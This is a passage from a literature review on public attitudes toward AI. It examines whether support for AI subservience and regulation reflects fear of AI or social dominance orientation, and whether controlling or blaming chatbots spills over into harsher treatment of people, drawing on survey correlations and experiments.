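I doubt these two answers show that. The welfare question is about how important the issue *is* in the imagined world, so a pessimist who cares about AIs could answer that people there ignore it. Respondents also rated how important it would be to reduce the share of sentient AIs that are unhappy, which measures concern more directly. Caution had no notable correlation with those ratings.

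In their report on the 2023 wave, Pauketat and colleagues raised the possibility that growing attention to the risks of AI reduces moral consideration of AIs. Perceived threat had risen significantly since 2021, while support for protecting sentient AIs had fallen slightly. They worried that sentient AIs could end up like farmed animals, which have little legal protection even though people acknowledge that they have feelings.

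The data so far provide little evidence of a trade-off. Support for protecting AIs fell, but not significantly, and the share favouring legal rights hardly changed. Moral concern for particular kinds of AI tended to rise, and rose significantly for animal-like companion robots. Even if average perceived threat had risen and average concern had clearly fallen, the changes might have happened in different people and for different reasons. ChatGPT was released between the two waves and could have affected both perceived threat and moral concern.

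Concern about AI risk also doesn't seem to rule out concern for AIs. In the 2023 supplement, 69% supported a six-month pause on AI development, and 68% agreed that we must not cause unnecessary suffering to language models if they develop the capacity to suffer. At least a third of respondents must have agreed with both, if we again ignore differences in who had an opinion on each.

### Problems with measuring subservience

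A statement that 85% of people accept does little to distinguish between them. Suppose researchers recorded only whether respondents agreed with the subservience statement and whether they were in the upper or lower half on SDO. Even if everyone who rejected subservience were in the lower half, the correlation would be only about .42. Too few people reject subservience to fill that half, so most people in it would still endorse subservience.

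The survey's scale of agreement makes this problem less severe, since it separates people who "strongly agree" from those who "somewhat agree". Correlations with subservience will still tend to be low, whatever causes people to endorse it. The problem would affect threat and SDO alike, so it doesn't explain why one might predict subservience better than the other.

One of the two statements in the AIMS substratism index, about using AIs at will, is itself a claim to control them, so scores on the index are bound to correlate to some degree with support for AI subservience.

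An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose subservience correlates .20 with the statement that AIs count for less and .40 with the statement about use at will, and the two statements correlate .50 with each other. The correlation between subservience and the combined index would be

(.20 + .40) / √(2 + 2 × .50) = .60 / 1.73 ≈ .35

A researcher might report a link of .35 between prejudice against AIs and the wish to control them. The link with the statement about moral worth would be only .20, and most of the difference would come from asking about control twice.

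Dropping the use-at-will statement would still leave some overlap. About three quarters of respondents agreed that artificial beings always count for less, and those who read "subservient" as lower in status may have taken that statement and the one about subservience to mean much the same thing. Asking whether an AI should follow human instructions even if its interests matter as much as a human's would separate obedience from status more clearly.

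### Trust and support for regulation

Support for regulation is easier to study, because the 2023 supplement had many questions about it. Large majorities supported slowing AI down, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Fewer (49%) thought AI development was too fast, while 30% thought the pace was fine and 2.5% thought it was too slow.

In *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock and colleagues (2025) used 2023 AIMS data and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of regulation, including both soft measures and bans. Support was also higher among people who trusted the government more, but lower among those who trusted AI companies and AI technology more.

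These results fit the idea that people support regulation out of caution. Worry about accidents or misuse would explain why people who trust the company that makes the machines want less regulation, whereas it is hard to see why that trust would matter if the aim were to keep machines in a lower position.

In the supplement, only 23% of respondents trusted AI companies to put safety before profits, and only 27% trusted the creators of an AI to keep control of it. Respondents trusted the government even less, but most still wanted it to regulate AI, perhaps because they thought a regulator they distrusted was better than none.

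Bullock and colleagues' findings are correlational, so they can't show that perceived risk causes support for regulation. They also concern support for regulating AI, not for keeping AI subservient.

### Experiments on autonomy and sentience

The four experiments in Pauketat and colleagues' *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience* also tested what makes AI seem threatening. All participants read about an invented assistant called Corion, which does calculations and looks up information. In the autonomous version, Corion switches itself on when a breeze cools the room, stops its calculations and decides to read about wind instead. In the non-autonomous version, it stays off until someone turns it on. In the sentient version, Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze, and in the non-sentient version it feels nothing.

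Participants then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues could stop. Afterwards they said how harmful AIs in general may be, whether they supported the three bans in the AIMS caution index, and how people should treat AIs.

The table gives the effect of each description in standard deviations. The figures for the third and fourth experiments were converted from the published test statistics. A dash means the effect was not significant.

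| Experiment | People | Corion described as | Perceived threat | Support for bans | Moral treatment of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | Autonomous | 0.28 | – | 0.44 |
| 2 | 256 | Sentient | 0.32 | 0.30 | – |
| 3 | 741 | Autonomous | 0.24 | – | 0.22 |
| 3 | 741 | Sentient | – | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Autonomous | 0.11 | – | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1,451 | Sentient | – | – | 0.28 |

Describing Corion as autonomous made people see AI as more threatening in all three experiments that tested this, while describing it as sentient did so in only one. The sentience description affected moral concern more than the autonomy description did, clearly in the third experiment but only slightly in the fourth.

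A few sentences describing Corion as autonomous made people both more worried about AIs and more willing to treat them well. This is evidence against a simple trade-off between worry about AIs and moral concern for them.

This result also counts somewhat against the domination explanation. If people saw an autonomous AI as an inferior overstepping its rank, they should have become less willing to treat it well, but on average they became more willing. However, the participants came from Prolific and leaned liberal, so the sample probably included few people who strongly favour hierarchy, and such people might have reacted differently.

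Autonomy did not significantly increase support for bans in any experiment. This is still compatible with fear leading people to want control, because the expected effect is small. Threat and support for bans correlated between .45 and .58. If that correlation arose entirely because threat increases support for bans, the first experiment should have raised support by about 0.28 × .51, or 0.14 standard deviations. The observed difference was 0.12, which is close to the prediction but far too small to be significant with 254 people.

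In the fourth experiment, the same calculation gives an expected effect of only 0.06. Even with 1,451 people, the researchers needed an effect of about 0.15 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. So the experiments don't show whether fear increases support for bans. They can only rule out a large effect from reading a short description of one assistant. Earlier research that Pauketat and colleagues review found that describing a robot as autonomous did increase support for halting robotics research.

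The effects of sentience on support for bans are harder to explain. Sentience raised support in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and made no difference in the fourth. The researchers suggest that the release of ChatGPT between the second and third experiments changed the context. They also thought that labelling the two qualities explicitly might have confused people, so they removed the labels in the fourth. Because the three results differ, it would be unwise to conclude much from any one of them.

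No experiment tested whether participants thought Corion should obey its boss. That question is more directly relevant to subservience than support for a global ban is.

### Fear or a wish to dominate?

The evidence that people support AI regulation out of fear is stronger than the evidence that they do so out of a wish to dominate AI. Perceived risk and distrust of AI companies both predict support. The dominance explanation depends mostly on the assumption that people who want to restrict something also want to rank above it. The lack of correlation between caution about AI and moral consideration for it doesn't support that assumption.

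Support for bans on altering humans is more ambiguous. In the 2023 supplement, 71% supported a ban on AI-enhanced humans and 72% a ban on robot-human hybrids, about the same as the 70% who supported a ban on sentient AI. A majority (59%) also opposed uploading human minds to computers. These views seem at first to be unrelated to dominating machines, since an enhanced human is still at least partly human.

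But people who want a strict hierarchy have often wanted to stop the ranks from mixing. Segregationists in the United States, for example, banned marriages between black and white people. The Sentience Institute says that similar prejudice and a fear of contamination may explain some of the support for these bans. It also suggests other possible motives, including a general sense that advanced AI is risky, a wish to keep humans distinct, fear of losing control, and a preference for the status quo. The percentages are consistent with any of these motives.

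If support for subservience really rose between 2021 and 2023, SDO is unlikely to explain the rise. SDO is a fairly stable trait, and there is no reason to think that Americans became much fonder of hierarchy in a year and a half. They did come to see AI as more of a threat in that time, and they were exposed to more stories and news about it. SDO could still explain which people endorse subservience.

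The rise may have causes other than greater fear. Agreement that humans may use artificial beings however they want also rose, by about six points, just outside the margin of error. Fear explains this poorly, because people who fear a machine don't usually conclude that everyone may do as they please with it. By 2023, many people had used ChatGPT to write emails or do homework, and they may have come to see AI as a tool that should do what they want. That attitude involves neither fear nor a preference for hierarchy, unless the person would keep it even if convinced that the tool had feelings.

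Fear and the wish to dominate can also overlap. The AIMS threat items don't specify how AIs may be "harmful", so one person may be thinking of a cyberattack and another of humans no longer being the most intelligent beings on Earth. Pauketat and colleagues point out that their measure combines tangible threats, such as losing jobs, with symbolic threats, such as losing what makes humans unique. A person who mainly fears that humanity will lose its top position would score high on threat, although their attitude is close to what the critics mean by domination.

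To separate the two explanations for why people want AI kept subservient, a survey would need to measure the same people's SDO, their perceptions of different kinds of threat, and their agreement that AI should be subservient. Neither AIMS nor the survey by Pauketat and Anthis did this.

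## Do people high in social dominance orientation want stricter control of AI?

The answer isn't known, because no published study appears to have measured social dominance orientation (SDO) in the same people as either the belief that AI should be subservient or support for strict regulation of AI. The critics' argument depends on this link more than on any other, because it would directly connect a preference for ranking people with the wish to control machines. In the closest studies, researchers looked at whether people high in SDO like AI, and the results conflict.

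### The measured pairs

The table shows which pairs of attitudes researchers have compared. Plain decimals are correlations, and β marks a standardized coefficient.

| | SDO | Speciesism | Substratism | Opposition to AI rights | AI subservience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speciesism | .27 to .56 | | | | |
| Substratism | .16 | Weak or none | | | |
| Opposition to AI rights | β = .02 | Animal items | β = .48 | | |
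| AI subservience | **None found** | Animal items | Same survey | Same survey | |
| Support for regulation | **None found** | Animal items | Same survey | About 0 | Same survey |

"Same survey" means the AIMS researchers asked the same people about both attitudes. "Animal items" means AIMS has questions about concern for animals but no speciesism scale. The two β values come from Pauketat and Anthis and are for the moral exclusion of AIs, the closest measure to opposition to AI rights. The "about 0" is for bans, since AIMS respondents' support for them was almost unrelated to how much moral consideration they gave sentient AIs.

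The SDO column has figures for views of animals and for what AIs deserve, but none for either form of control. Anyone could calculate most of the other missing figures from the public AIMS data, but not the SDO ones, because the main AIMS waves of 2021 and 2023 didn't measure SDO. A researcher who already has an SDO scale in a questionnaire could get a first answer by adding the one AIMS statement about subservience.

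### What SDO might predict

The critics expect people high in SDO to want AI ranked below humans. If they're right, SDO should correlate with support for AI subservience and for using AIs at will, and with opposition to AI rights. It's less clear what this view predicts about regulation, because a rule that companies must test a model before releasing it doesn't rank the model above or below anyone.

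People high in SDO might instead oppose regulation because they see AI as a way to get ahead. Weiß and colleagues note that such people may see the world as a competition in which pursuing dominance is crucial. That outlook gives them a reason to resist rules that slow down their own company or country. For example, a factory owner might want robots that follow every order but no inspectors in the building. He would strongly agree that AI should be subservient and strongly disagree that the state should regulate it.

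*Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* provides some evidence, from experiments and very large collections of text, that people associate AI more closely with dominant groups than with others. A person who favours those groups may then favour AI too. On the other hand, Jovančević and colleagues suggest that men high in SDO could see AI as a levelling force that threatens their privileged position. Such men would have a reason to restrict AI to protect their rank among people, even if they did not care about the rank of AI itself.

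The critics' prediction and the competitive prediction both imply that people higher in social dominance orientation will tend to support AI subservience more. Researchers therefore couldn't distinguish the two predictions by measuring only support for subservience. They would also need to ask about regulation.

SDO may also be unrelated to people's views on AI. The scale measures attitudes to groups in society, and most people probably don't think of a chatbot as a member of one. They may see controlling it as using a machine, like running a dishwasher, rather than as a social hierarchy.

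The dictator game of Weiß and colleagues gives this idea some support. Participants offered an average of €4.16 out of €5 to a person of equal status, €3.58 to a person of higher status, €3.69 to a person of lower status and €1.32 to an AI. Participants who offered more to one kind of person tended to offer more to the others (correlations of .49 to .67), but offers to people correlated only weakly with offers to the AI (.10 to .20). People higher in SDO gave less to equals, to people of higher status (r = −.32) and to people of lower status (−.28). SDO had a weaker correlation with offers to the AI, but there were so few participants that the true value could be anywhere from about −.32 to .07.

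The offers fit the idea that participants put the AI in a separate category from people. They fit the critics' prediction less well, even for the human recipients. Under that prediction, people high in SDO should have treated higher-status people better than lower-status people, but they didn't.

Other researchers think AI can be a kind of social group. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, which reports four studies, argues that AI can serve as an outgroup, which encourages people to see all humans as one group. If many people come to think this way, SDO may start to apply to AI even if it didn't in 2020. But a stronger sense of common humanity could also make differences of rank among humans seem less important, so it isn't obvious that people high in SDO would adopt this view.

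### SDO, authoritarianism and liking for AI

In their Serbian survey on ChatGPT, Jovančević and colleagues also measured right-wing authoritarianism and attitudes to AI in general. Most participants were young, and 72% were women. The table shows the standardized coefficients for men and women separately, with significant ones in bold. A dash means the researchers dropped the link from the final model because it was not significant.

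| Attitude | SDO, men | SDO, women | Authoritarianism, men | Authoritarianism, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive view of AI in general | .17 | **.16** | **−.21** | −.04 |
| ChatGPT may impair people's thinking | **.22** | **−.11** | **.32** | .09 |
| ChatGPT is a danger to humanity | – | – | .09 | **.13** |

Men and women high in SDO tended to see AI in general more positively, by almost the same amount. The result for men just missed significance (p = .056), probably because the sample included far fewer men. The sexes differed on whether ChatGPT impairs people's thinking. The researchers did not test that difference, but judging by the p-values it is about three and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

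The last row is the most relevant to control, because people who see AI as dangerous are more likely to want it restricted. SDO had no direct link with seeing ChatGPT as a danger to humanity in either men or women. This is mild evidence against the idea that people high in SDO want AI controlled because they find it threatening.

Among women, the link between SDO and views of AI also depended on how much they knew about AI. Women higher in SDO had slightly more negative views of AI if they knew little about it (a slope of about .12 at one standard deviation below average knowledge) and slightly less negative views if they knew a lot (about −.12). Hostility that came from a preference for hierarchy might be expected to persist among women who understood the technology better, but it did not.

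The second study included 117 Serbians and 112 Germans. No link with SDO remained in the Serbian sample. In the German sample, people higher in SDO were less likely to see ChatGPT as a useful personal assistant (β = −.23). Germans higher in authoritarianism had more negative views of AI (β = .25) but were also more likely to see ChatGPT as a good learning tool (β = .22).

These figures are uncertain. The researchers measured SDO with only three items, and the scale's alpha was .36 in the large Serbian sample. Reliability that low shrinks correlations to about 60% of their true size (the square root of .36 is .6), so a true correlation of .27 would appear as .16. The three items may also measure somewhat different things. The researchers revised their models after seeing the data and describe the analyses as exploratory.

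Authoritarianism is more clearly linked to support for one use of AI, surveillance. Asbrock, Mayerl and colleagues (2022), in *'AI Takeover… doesn’t sound that bad!'*, surveyed 1,027 Germans online and found that people high in authoritarianism were much more favourable to it. They were slightly more favourable to AI in self-driving vehicles, and their views of AI in robots did not differ significantly from other people's. So the people who most value obedience seem to welcome AI when the authorities use it to watch and control others, but the survey doesn't show whether they also want AI itself strictly controlled.

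A link between SDO and attitudes to an AI product can also reflect attitudes to other people rather than to AI. *Exploring the general acceptance factor for shared automated vehicles* included SDO because people high in it prefer to keep their distance from those they consider lower in the hierarchy. They might refuse to share a self-driving taxi because of who else could be in it.

Traits close to SDO are weakly related to liking AI. In a sample of 298 Americans, *Attitudes towards AI* reports that a positive view of AI correlated at −.12 with psychopathy, −.11 with Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and −.06 with narcissism. Only the correlation with psychopathy was significant, and it accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in views of AI. Agreeable people, who tend to be warm and cooperative, liked AI somewhat more (r = .22).

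The findings on agreeableness also show why none of these results can substitute for a measure of support for controlling AI. Jovančević and colleagues cite earlier research in which more agreeable people were more supportive of strict AI regulation, so agreeable people seem both to like AI more and to want it regulated more. People can hold both views, just as many enjoy flying and want strict rules for airlines. Even a solid finding that people high in SDO like AI therefore wouldn't show that they oppose controlling it.

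*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026) describes it as still an open question what role values such as tradition, authority and loyalty play in people's reactions to the mistreatment of robots.

### Why the missing correlation can't be inferred

People high in SDO are more speciesist, and speciesist people might want AI kept subservient. It doesn't follow that people high in SDO want AI kept subservient, because two correlations imply a third only if they are very strong.

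Call the three measures a, b and c. The partial correlation between a and c, with b held fixed, can't go below −1 or above 1. Setting it to each of these limits in the partial-correlation formula and solving for r_ac gives the lowest and highest possible values of the third correlation:

r_ab × r_bc ± √((1 − r_ab²)(1 − r_bc²))

If SDO correlates .4 with speciesism (a realistic figure) and speciesism correlates .3 with support for AI subservience (a guess), the correlation between SDO and support for subservience could be anywhere from about −.75 to .99. These limits are .4 × .3 ± √((1 − .4²)(1 − .3²)), or about .12 ± .87.

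The extremes are unrealistic, because they would require SDO to completely determine support for subservience among people who are equally speciesist. But even under more modest assumptions, the sign of the third correlation is uncertain. If the partial correlation is between −.3 and .3, the third correlation is between about −.14 and .38.

Two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only if their squares add up to more than 1, as they do when both are .71. The strongest correlation between SDO and speciesism in the published studies is .56, so speciesism would have to correlate at least .83 with support for subservience to guarantee a positive correlation between SDO and that support. Attitude researchers almost never find correlations that high between two different attitudes.

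Inferring one correlation from two others can fail in real data too. In the same sample of 298 Americans, people who scored higher on psychopathy were clearly less conscientious (−.36), even though more extraverted people scored higher on both psychopathy (.27) and conscientiousness (.25). Chaining the two positive correlations would have wrongly predicted that people high in psychopathy are a little more conscientious than others.

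Two plausible lines of reasoning give opposite answers about whether people high in social dominance orientation (SDO) want stricter regulation of AI. People high in SDO tend to be conservative, and American conservatives are somewhat more supportive of bans on advanced AI, which suggests that people high in SDO want more restriction. But people high in SDO also have less concern for others, while people who support strict regulation tend to be agreeable and to score higher on honesty-humility, a trait that involves sincerity and little sense of entitlement. This suggests that people high in SDO want less restriction. Without data on both SDO and support for regulation from the same people, there's no good way to choose between the two.

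### Political orientation is a poor stand-in for SDO

Nearly every survey about AI asks about politics, so conservatism can serve as a rough measure of SDO. The largest relevant dataset comes from Pauketat and colleagues' study of imagined futures, which covered 2,401 Americans from the 2021 and 2023 AIMS waves. More conservative respondents were more supportive of bans on sentient AI and altered humans (r = .17) and saw AI as more threatening (r = .17). Perceived threat correlated much more strongly with support for bans (r = .47). With threat held fixed, the correlation between conservatism and support for bans falls to about .10, so perceived threat may explain around 40% of the original correlation.

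The .17 correlation between conservatism and support for bans has different implications for SDO under different assumptions, which can't be tested with these data. Suppose that SDO correlates .50 with conservatism. If conservatives support bans more only because they are higher in SDO, SDO must correlate .34 with support for bans (.17 / .50). If SDO is related to support for bans only because people high in SDO tend to be conservative, the correlation is about .09 (.17 × .50). If SDO itself makes people less willing to ban things (β = −.20) while other parts of conservatism make them more willing (β = .27), conservatism would still correlate .17 with support for bans, but SDO would correlate −.07 with it. The rough figure of .22 for SDO and subservience depends on the first of these assumptions.

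The study's main results are even harder to use because they measure expectations rather than preferences. Liberals gave higher ratings than conservatives on all six forecasts about a future with sentient AIs (β between .06 and .11). They more strongly expected that AIs would be exploited for their labour, treated cruelly and used in research, and that AI welfare would be an important social issue. Treating agreement with these forecasts as approval would make liberals look more domineering than conservatives.

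Liberals also thought it more important to reduce the share of unhappy sentient AIs (β = .11), which fits their generally wider moral concern. Pauketat and colleagues cite earlier findings that liberals put more weight on care and fairness. This difference in concern has little to do with whether AI should take orders.

The political pattern also changes with the question and the country. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of several countries including Brazil, India and South Africa, political ideology had no significant relation to support for AI regulation. People who saw AI as riskier were more supportive, and so were people who knew more about it. Trust in technology firms made no significant difference, whereas *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock and colleagues' analysis of the American AIMS data, found that people who trusted AI companies more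 were less supportive. Greater perceived risk predicted more support in both analyses, and the American one controlled for political orientation.

Among local US officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023, conservatives seem to want less regulation of AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* gives a coefficient of −0.363 for general support for AI regulation. This appears to be the effect of being a Republican, since the coefficients for higher corporate taxes, a universal basic income and a stronger safety net are also negative. An official who dislikes regulation in general will probably dislike regulating AI, whatever they think of machines. Few ordinary people have such a consistent outlook. *Conditional Values* (2026), which covers 24 national settings, argues that people's views of AI need not yet form a single ideology, and that groups with similar values contain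 both supporters and critics of AI.

Conservatism also combines traits that can have opposite associations with views of AI. In the large Serbian sample, men higher in SDO had a more positive view of AI (β = .17), while men higher in authoritarianism had a more negative one (β = −.21). These associations would largely cancel out in a political scale that reflected the two traits equally. Whatever the correlation between the traits, the scale would correlate with these men's views of AI at no more than .05 in either direction. A researcher who had only that scale might wrongly conclude that ideology is unrelated to attitudes to AI.

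### Moral opposition to AI

Some people oppose AI on moral grounds that have little to do with its practical risks. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, De Mello and colleagues asked people in two studies about four uses of AI. Most participants did not oppose these uses, but most of those who did said they would remain opposed even if AI proved beneficial. An earlier abstract of the paper mentions this disregard for risks and benefits for three of the four uses: AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI. People who opposed one use also tended to oppose the others, a pattern best explained by a single underlying attitude.

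Moralization of AI is linked to behaviour as well as opinions. People who scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less, according to Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), a blog post about the paper. The researchers measured some people's convictions as much as 573 days before the behaviour.

People who would still object to AI if it turned out to be beneficial can be acting out of caution, because someone can accept that a technology is useful and still think it too dangerous. A critic of AI control could fairly say that caution doesn't explain the views of some opponents, since a cautious person should change their mind when the facts change. But refusing to change one's mind isn't enough to show a wish to dominate. Someone may object to AI companions because they think companies are exploiting lonely people, and they would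 still think so however satisfied the users were.

De Mello and colleagues found individual differences that predict opposition to particular uses of AI, but their abstract doesn't mention SDO. Their studies are also about whether people should use AI, not who should control it. A useful follow-up would be to ask opponents whether they would accept the same AI if it obeyed humans perfectly. Someone who objects to AI companions out of concern for lonely people would probably still say no, while someone who mainly wants machines to be subordinate to humans would have much less reason to object.

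## Would a correlation show that controlling AI makes people more domineering?

A correlation between social dominance orientation (SDO) and wanting AI under strict control would not show that control makes people domineering, because at least two other explanations would also fit it. No published experiment appears to have put people in charge of an AI and then measured their SDO. Researchers have tested related ideas, such as whether blaming a chatbot makes people harsher toward a colleague, but the results conflict.

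### Three explanations for one correlation

Domineering people may favour controlling AI because they like hierarchies in general. Alternatively, exercising control may make people domineering. For example, a manager who spends all day ordering software around might start to treat her staff the same way. Or a third factor, such as a strict upbringing, could give someone both a taste for hierarchy and a habit of controlling machines, without either one affecting the other.

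Critics of AI control mostly argue that it expresses a desire to dominate that people already have. Whether control creates that desire is a separate question, and one that matters more for policy. If control only reveals who is domineering, giving up control would leave those people as domineering as before.

A one-time survey would give the same result in all three cases. A correlation of .20, for example, would appear if a rise of one standard deviation in SDO raised support for control by .20 standard deviations, or if the same rise in support for control raised SDO by that much. It would also appear if neither affected the other but some third factor correlated .45 with both, since .45 × .45 ≈ .20.

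Asking more questions in the same survey helps only a little, because a suspected third factor, such as fear of AI, may itself be an effect of SDO.

Other designs would give different results under the three explanations:

| Explanation | One-time survey | Same people over several years | Experiment that puts some people in charge of an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domineering people favour control | r = .20 | Rises in SDO come before rises in support for control | SDO doesn't change |
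| Control makes people domineering | r = .20 | People who take up control later rise in SDO | SDO rises |
| A third factor produces both | r = .20 | Neither predicts change in the other once the factor is held fixed | SDO doesn't change |

The experiment in the last column can't show whether being domineering leads people to favor controlling AI or a third factor causes both. To find out, researchers would have to change the suspected factor, for instance by reassuring some participants about the dangers of AI, and see whether both attitudes change.

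### Following people over time

In a panel survey, researchers ask the same people the same questions repeatedly and compare each person's answers with their earlier ones. This removes lasting differences between people, such as their upbringing, from the comparison.

A correlation across people may not reflect change within a person. People who have more contact with other ethnic groups tend to be less prejudiced, as we would expect if contact reduced prejudice. But Hodson and Meleady (2024), in *Replicating and extending Sengupta et al. (2023)*, found that contact predicted no change in bias within the same person over time. SDO could likewise correlate with control without control predicting any change in a person's SDO.

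A panel survey on AI would need to follow people for a long time, because SDO barely changes over a few months. Even if SDO rose after people started controlling AI, that wouldn't prove that controlling AI caused the rise. A promotion might give someone both AI agents and a team of people to supervise, and supervising the people could be what raised their SDO.

Random assignment solves this problem because it makes the groups alike on average before the experiment starts. But researchers need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Half an hour with a chatbot is also unlikely to shift a trait as stable as SDO. Behaviour toward another person is easier to shift, but things like a bad mood also affect it.

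### Does blaming a chatbot carry over to people?

Schneier on Security's *Don't Talk to People Like They're Chatbots* (2024) predicted that chatbots will train people to talk to each other with the "cold precision" of a programmer, but it offered no data. Guingrich and Graziano's *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out two possible effects of mistreating an AI. A man who shouts at a chatbot might release his anger and shout less at his family, or he might get into the habit of shouting and shout at them more.

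They think practice is more likely, partly because research on venting suggests that it feeds anger instead of reducing it. They also acknowledge that evidence on how people treat each other after dealing with AI was limited and sometimes indirect. One example they give is a 2020 study of 18 families with voice assistants, in which a parent said their son had started shouting because Google responded to that tone. This is weak evidence, because children start shouting for many reasons.

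In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) ran a more direct test. They recruited Americans who supervise other people at work and had them use ChatGPT to write a public statement for a company whose toy had made children ill. Participants then asked ChatGPT twice to improve its answer, and were randomly assigned to praise it, blame it, get angry at it or stay neutral as they did so. They did the same in a second task, about an ethical dilemma.

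Afterwards, everyone wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate, Jamie, who had forgotten a critical test before a product release. Two raters who didn't know which group each writer was in scored the emails from 1 to 5. After exclusions, 151 emails remained. The last column below is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Rating of the email | After blaming ChatGPT | After praising ChatGPT | Difference in standard deviations |
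|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 | 0.70 |
| Unfriendliness and hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 | 0.79 |

These differences are large, but a study with groups of about 38 people can reliably detect only large differences, and small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. Bernays and colleagues also don't report how either group compared with the neutral one, so blaming ChatGPT may have made people harsher, or praising it may have made them kinder. They also don't report that people who got angry at ChatGPT wrote harsher emails, as we would expect if hostility in general carried over.

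The email also closely resembled the earlier tasks. Participants had just been telling ChatGPT that it should be ashamed of its work on a product scandal, and then they wrote to someone who had botched a product test. The same tone may simply have lingered for a few minutes.

Every group in the experiment gave ChatGPT orders. Even the people who praised it told it to do the work again. The experiment therefore compared ways of giving orders and did not test whether giving orders to an AI makes people more domineering than not giving them.

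Over a longer period, talking to a chatbot seems to do little. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Overall, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, but the trial didn't randomly assign how humanlike they saw it, and the main score counted helpful and harmful effects alike. The trial also didn't ask anyone to command or insult Replika.

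The chatbot's behavior may matter too. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 Americans chat with a bot, which in most cases argued against their political views. When the bot also accepted other positions and asked questions, participants felt warmer toward people who disagreed with them. A conversation with a machine can therefore change attitudes to people, but this experiment varied the bot's behavior rather than the user's.

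The Sentience Institute has a project on spillover from interactions with robots in Japan, but Pauketat's January 2026 summary gives no results. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) uses "spillover" differently, to mean that people judge all AIs for what one AI did, which has no bearing on how they treat humans.

### Robots as outsiders

In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) report six studies with about 3,000 people, in which reminding people of robots mostly made them less prejudiced. If drawing a line between humans and machines encouraged people to draw lines between humans, the reminders should have made them more prejudiced. They argue that robots make the differences between humans look small, since a Christian and a Muslim are both flesh and blood despite their different beliefs.

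The first study was a survey, in which people who felt more anxious about robots were slightly less prejudiced (correlations of −.16 to −.25). The other five were experiments:

| People | What the robot group did | Result compared with the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 323 | Read that robots are taking over jobs (the others read that this is a fad) | Slightly less prejudice (0.19 to 0.22 standard deviations) |
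| 599 | Rated a humanoid robot as well as human outgroups as a child's spouse, doctor, politician and so on | Rated the outgroups 7.7 points higher out of 100 |
| 729 | Shared out bonuses in an imaginary community that included robots | Gave Black workers $1.29 less than White workers, instead of $4.67 less |
| 583 | Wrote about the growing robot workforce | Identified with more human groups, but were no less prejudiced |
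| 607 | Read that robots may soon marry people and run for office | Rated outgroups 5.2 points higher out of 100 |

The average reduction in measured prejudice across all six studies was 0.26 standard deviations. Some of this may be an effect of comparison, since someone who has just imagined a robot as a son-in-law may find almost any human more acceptable without having become less prejudiced.

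The effect may also not hold outside the laboratory. Jackson and colleagues gathered data on 37 countries and found that prejudice grew more where automation had advanced faster over 42 years, partly because unemployment rose. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* also links automation to hostility to immigrants, whom many workers see as rivals for jobs. *Perspective Taking and Non-Human Groups* cites findings in both directions and concludes that the direction of the effect is not yet fully understood. People may come together when robots seem like a new kind of outsider, but turn against each other when robots take their jobs.

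None of these participants controlled a robot, and in the bonus experiment the robots had roughly equal status with the humans. The studies are some evidence that people can see machines as outsiders without becoming more prejudiced, but they don't show what happens when people control the machines.

### Humanlike machines

Seeing machines as similar to humans may also do harm. *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) reports five studies of AI that seems to have social and emotional abilities. People attributed a more humanlike mind to such AI, and then saw actual humans as less human. Guingrich and Graziano describe one of the experiments, in which people watched a video of a robot either dancing or moving objects. Those who saw it dance were more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers.

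Kim and McGill propose assimilation as the explanation. When people put humans and machines in the same mental category, their idea of a human moves closer to their idea of a machine. Dolan (2025) describes a result that fits this explanation in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*. The effect reversed when the robot had superhuman abilities, which set it clearly apart from people. The LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) accordingly advises companies to emphasise how AI differs from humans.

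If this is right, seeing AI as humanlike could lead a person to treat other people worse, even if they never give an AI an order. Simply talking to an AI may also make people harsher toward others. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in two preregistered studies with more than a thousand people in total. An experiment on controlling AI would therefore need a comparison group that talks to the same AI without controlling it. Otherwise, the researchers might attribute to control an effect that comes from talking to an AI at all.

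### A causal test with animals

Research on attitudes to animals has gone beyond correlations to experiments. In *When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern*, Bastian, Costello and colleagues (2012) changed how similar participants thought animals and humans were, then measured their concern for both animals and people. In the main experiment, 109 non-vegetarian Canadian students each wrote an essay on what makes animals similar to humans, what makes humans similar to animals, or what makes telephones similar to computers.

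The first two questions lead people to think differently, even though they sound equivalent, because people know far more about humans than about animals. If people start with a pig and look for its features in humans, they find most of them, including the ability to feel pain. When they start with a human instead, they soon think of language, art and law, which pigs lack, and the two seem very different.

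| Measure | Animals are like humans | Humans are like animals | Telephones and computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of animal for which students felt a moral obligation to show concern | 14.6 | 10.7 | 10.9 |
| Speciesism (1–5) | 2.15 | 2.61 | 2.54 |
| Willingness to stand up for marginalised human groups (0–100) | 82.8 | 71.4 | 77.0 |

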